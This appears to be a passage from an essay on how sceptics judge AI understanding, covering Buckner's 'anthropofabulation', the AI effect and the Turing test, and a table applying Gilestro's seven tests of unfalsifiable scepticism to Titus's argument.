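Sceptics can also distort the question by asking machines to do more than people can. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability "anthropofabulation". Researchers on animal behaviour long tried not to credit animals with humanlike abilities they lacked, and more recently began to worry about overlooking real ones. Buckner thinks AI researchers have paid too little attention to the human side of the comparison. Critics complain that the Go program AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner argues that people learn from far more examples than common sense supposes, and that their decisions are often as opaque as a network's.

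Buckner deliberately leaves language out of this discussion, but the charge applies to part of Titus's argument. She assumes that people understand language, and in the Linda case she contrasts word vectors with the more flattering of two theories about people, that they judge what is typical of Linda rather than just follow associations. She acknowledges that psychologists don't agree on which theory is right. Association certainly affects some human responses. Grzankowski and colleagues describe experiments in which people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired", "dream" and "wake", and later confidently remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on it. A fair comparison would require showing that the semantic explanation is better than the associative one for people as well. It surely is for much of what people do, such as fetching a chair when asked, but perhaps not for how they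 respond to the Linda case.

Standards can also shift after a machine has met them. Observers call this the AI effect, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler is often credited with its motto, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Gilestro's example is the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation. In one version, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, and GPT-4.5 later passed the original version, in which the judge questions a person and a machine together. According to Gilestro, some people who had taken the test seriously then began calling it a test of deception or fluency. He grants that many philosophers had rejected the test long before any machine passed it, so their standards hadn't shifted.

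Changing a test can be good science, as when researchers removed the cues from BERT's test. But it is suspicious to replace a standard only because a machine has met it.

Gilestro's most extreme example of a fixed verdict is the case of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in eighteenth-century Boston. Printers refused to believe that she had written her poems, so eighteen prominent men questioned her and certified that she had. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet. Gilestro argues that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind, because he had already decided what an African could achieve. He stresses that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning, and that nothing in the dispute about AI resembles the wrongs done to enslaved people.

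### Testing the sceptic

Gilestro offers seven tests for scepticism that evidence can't reach. Failing any one of the first three below is enough to show the problem. The other four count only as part of a wider pattern, because a single objection of that sort may be reasonable. He doesn't assess Titus, but her paper contains enough to apply them:

| Test | Sign of trouble | Titus |
|---|---|---|
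| Falsifiability | No evidence could change the verdict | Passes, since she names evidence that would |
| Invisible absence | The machine lacks an essence that nobody could observe | Passes, since the missing property is a causal role |
| Precedence of what the thing is | The verdict follows from the kind of thing it is | Mostly passes, though she leans heavily on the training objective |
| Consistency | Machines face a standard that people don't | Mixed, since she has one criterion but assumes that people meet it |
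| Shifting goalposts | The standard changes once a machine meets it | Passes so far, since she fixed the criterion in print |
| Mechanism | The objection concerns how the system works, whatever it achieves | Shows this sign openly, and defends it |
| Contamination | Having learned from examples disqualifies the system | Passes, since she raises it only as one possible explanation |

The mechanism test is a weak reason to reject Titus's view. Gilestro also wants evidence about how a system works to affect the verdict, as long as it can count in the machine's favour too, and Titus allows that.

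Her result on falsifiability needs qualifying. She would accept evidence from either a model's behaviour or its internal workings, but because she never limits what counts as a statistic, a determined defender of her view could explain away the behavioural evidence. Evidence from the model's internal workings is harder to dismiss.

Gilestro also challenges sceptics to say at what point they would concede that a system is doing more than mimicking intelligence. He calls this the concession test. Sceptics must describe, before seeing the results, a test that someone could run and that applies equally to people and animals. Titus's criterion is on record and applies to any system, but she doesn't say how many of a model's states must pass, or exactly which rival explanation a semantic one must beat. Nobody could yet run her test and be sure that she would accept the result.
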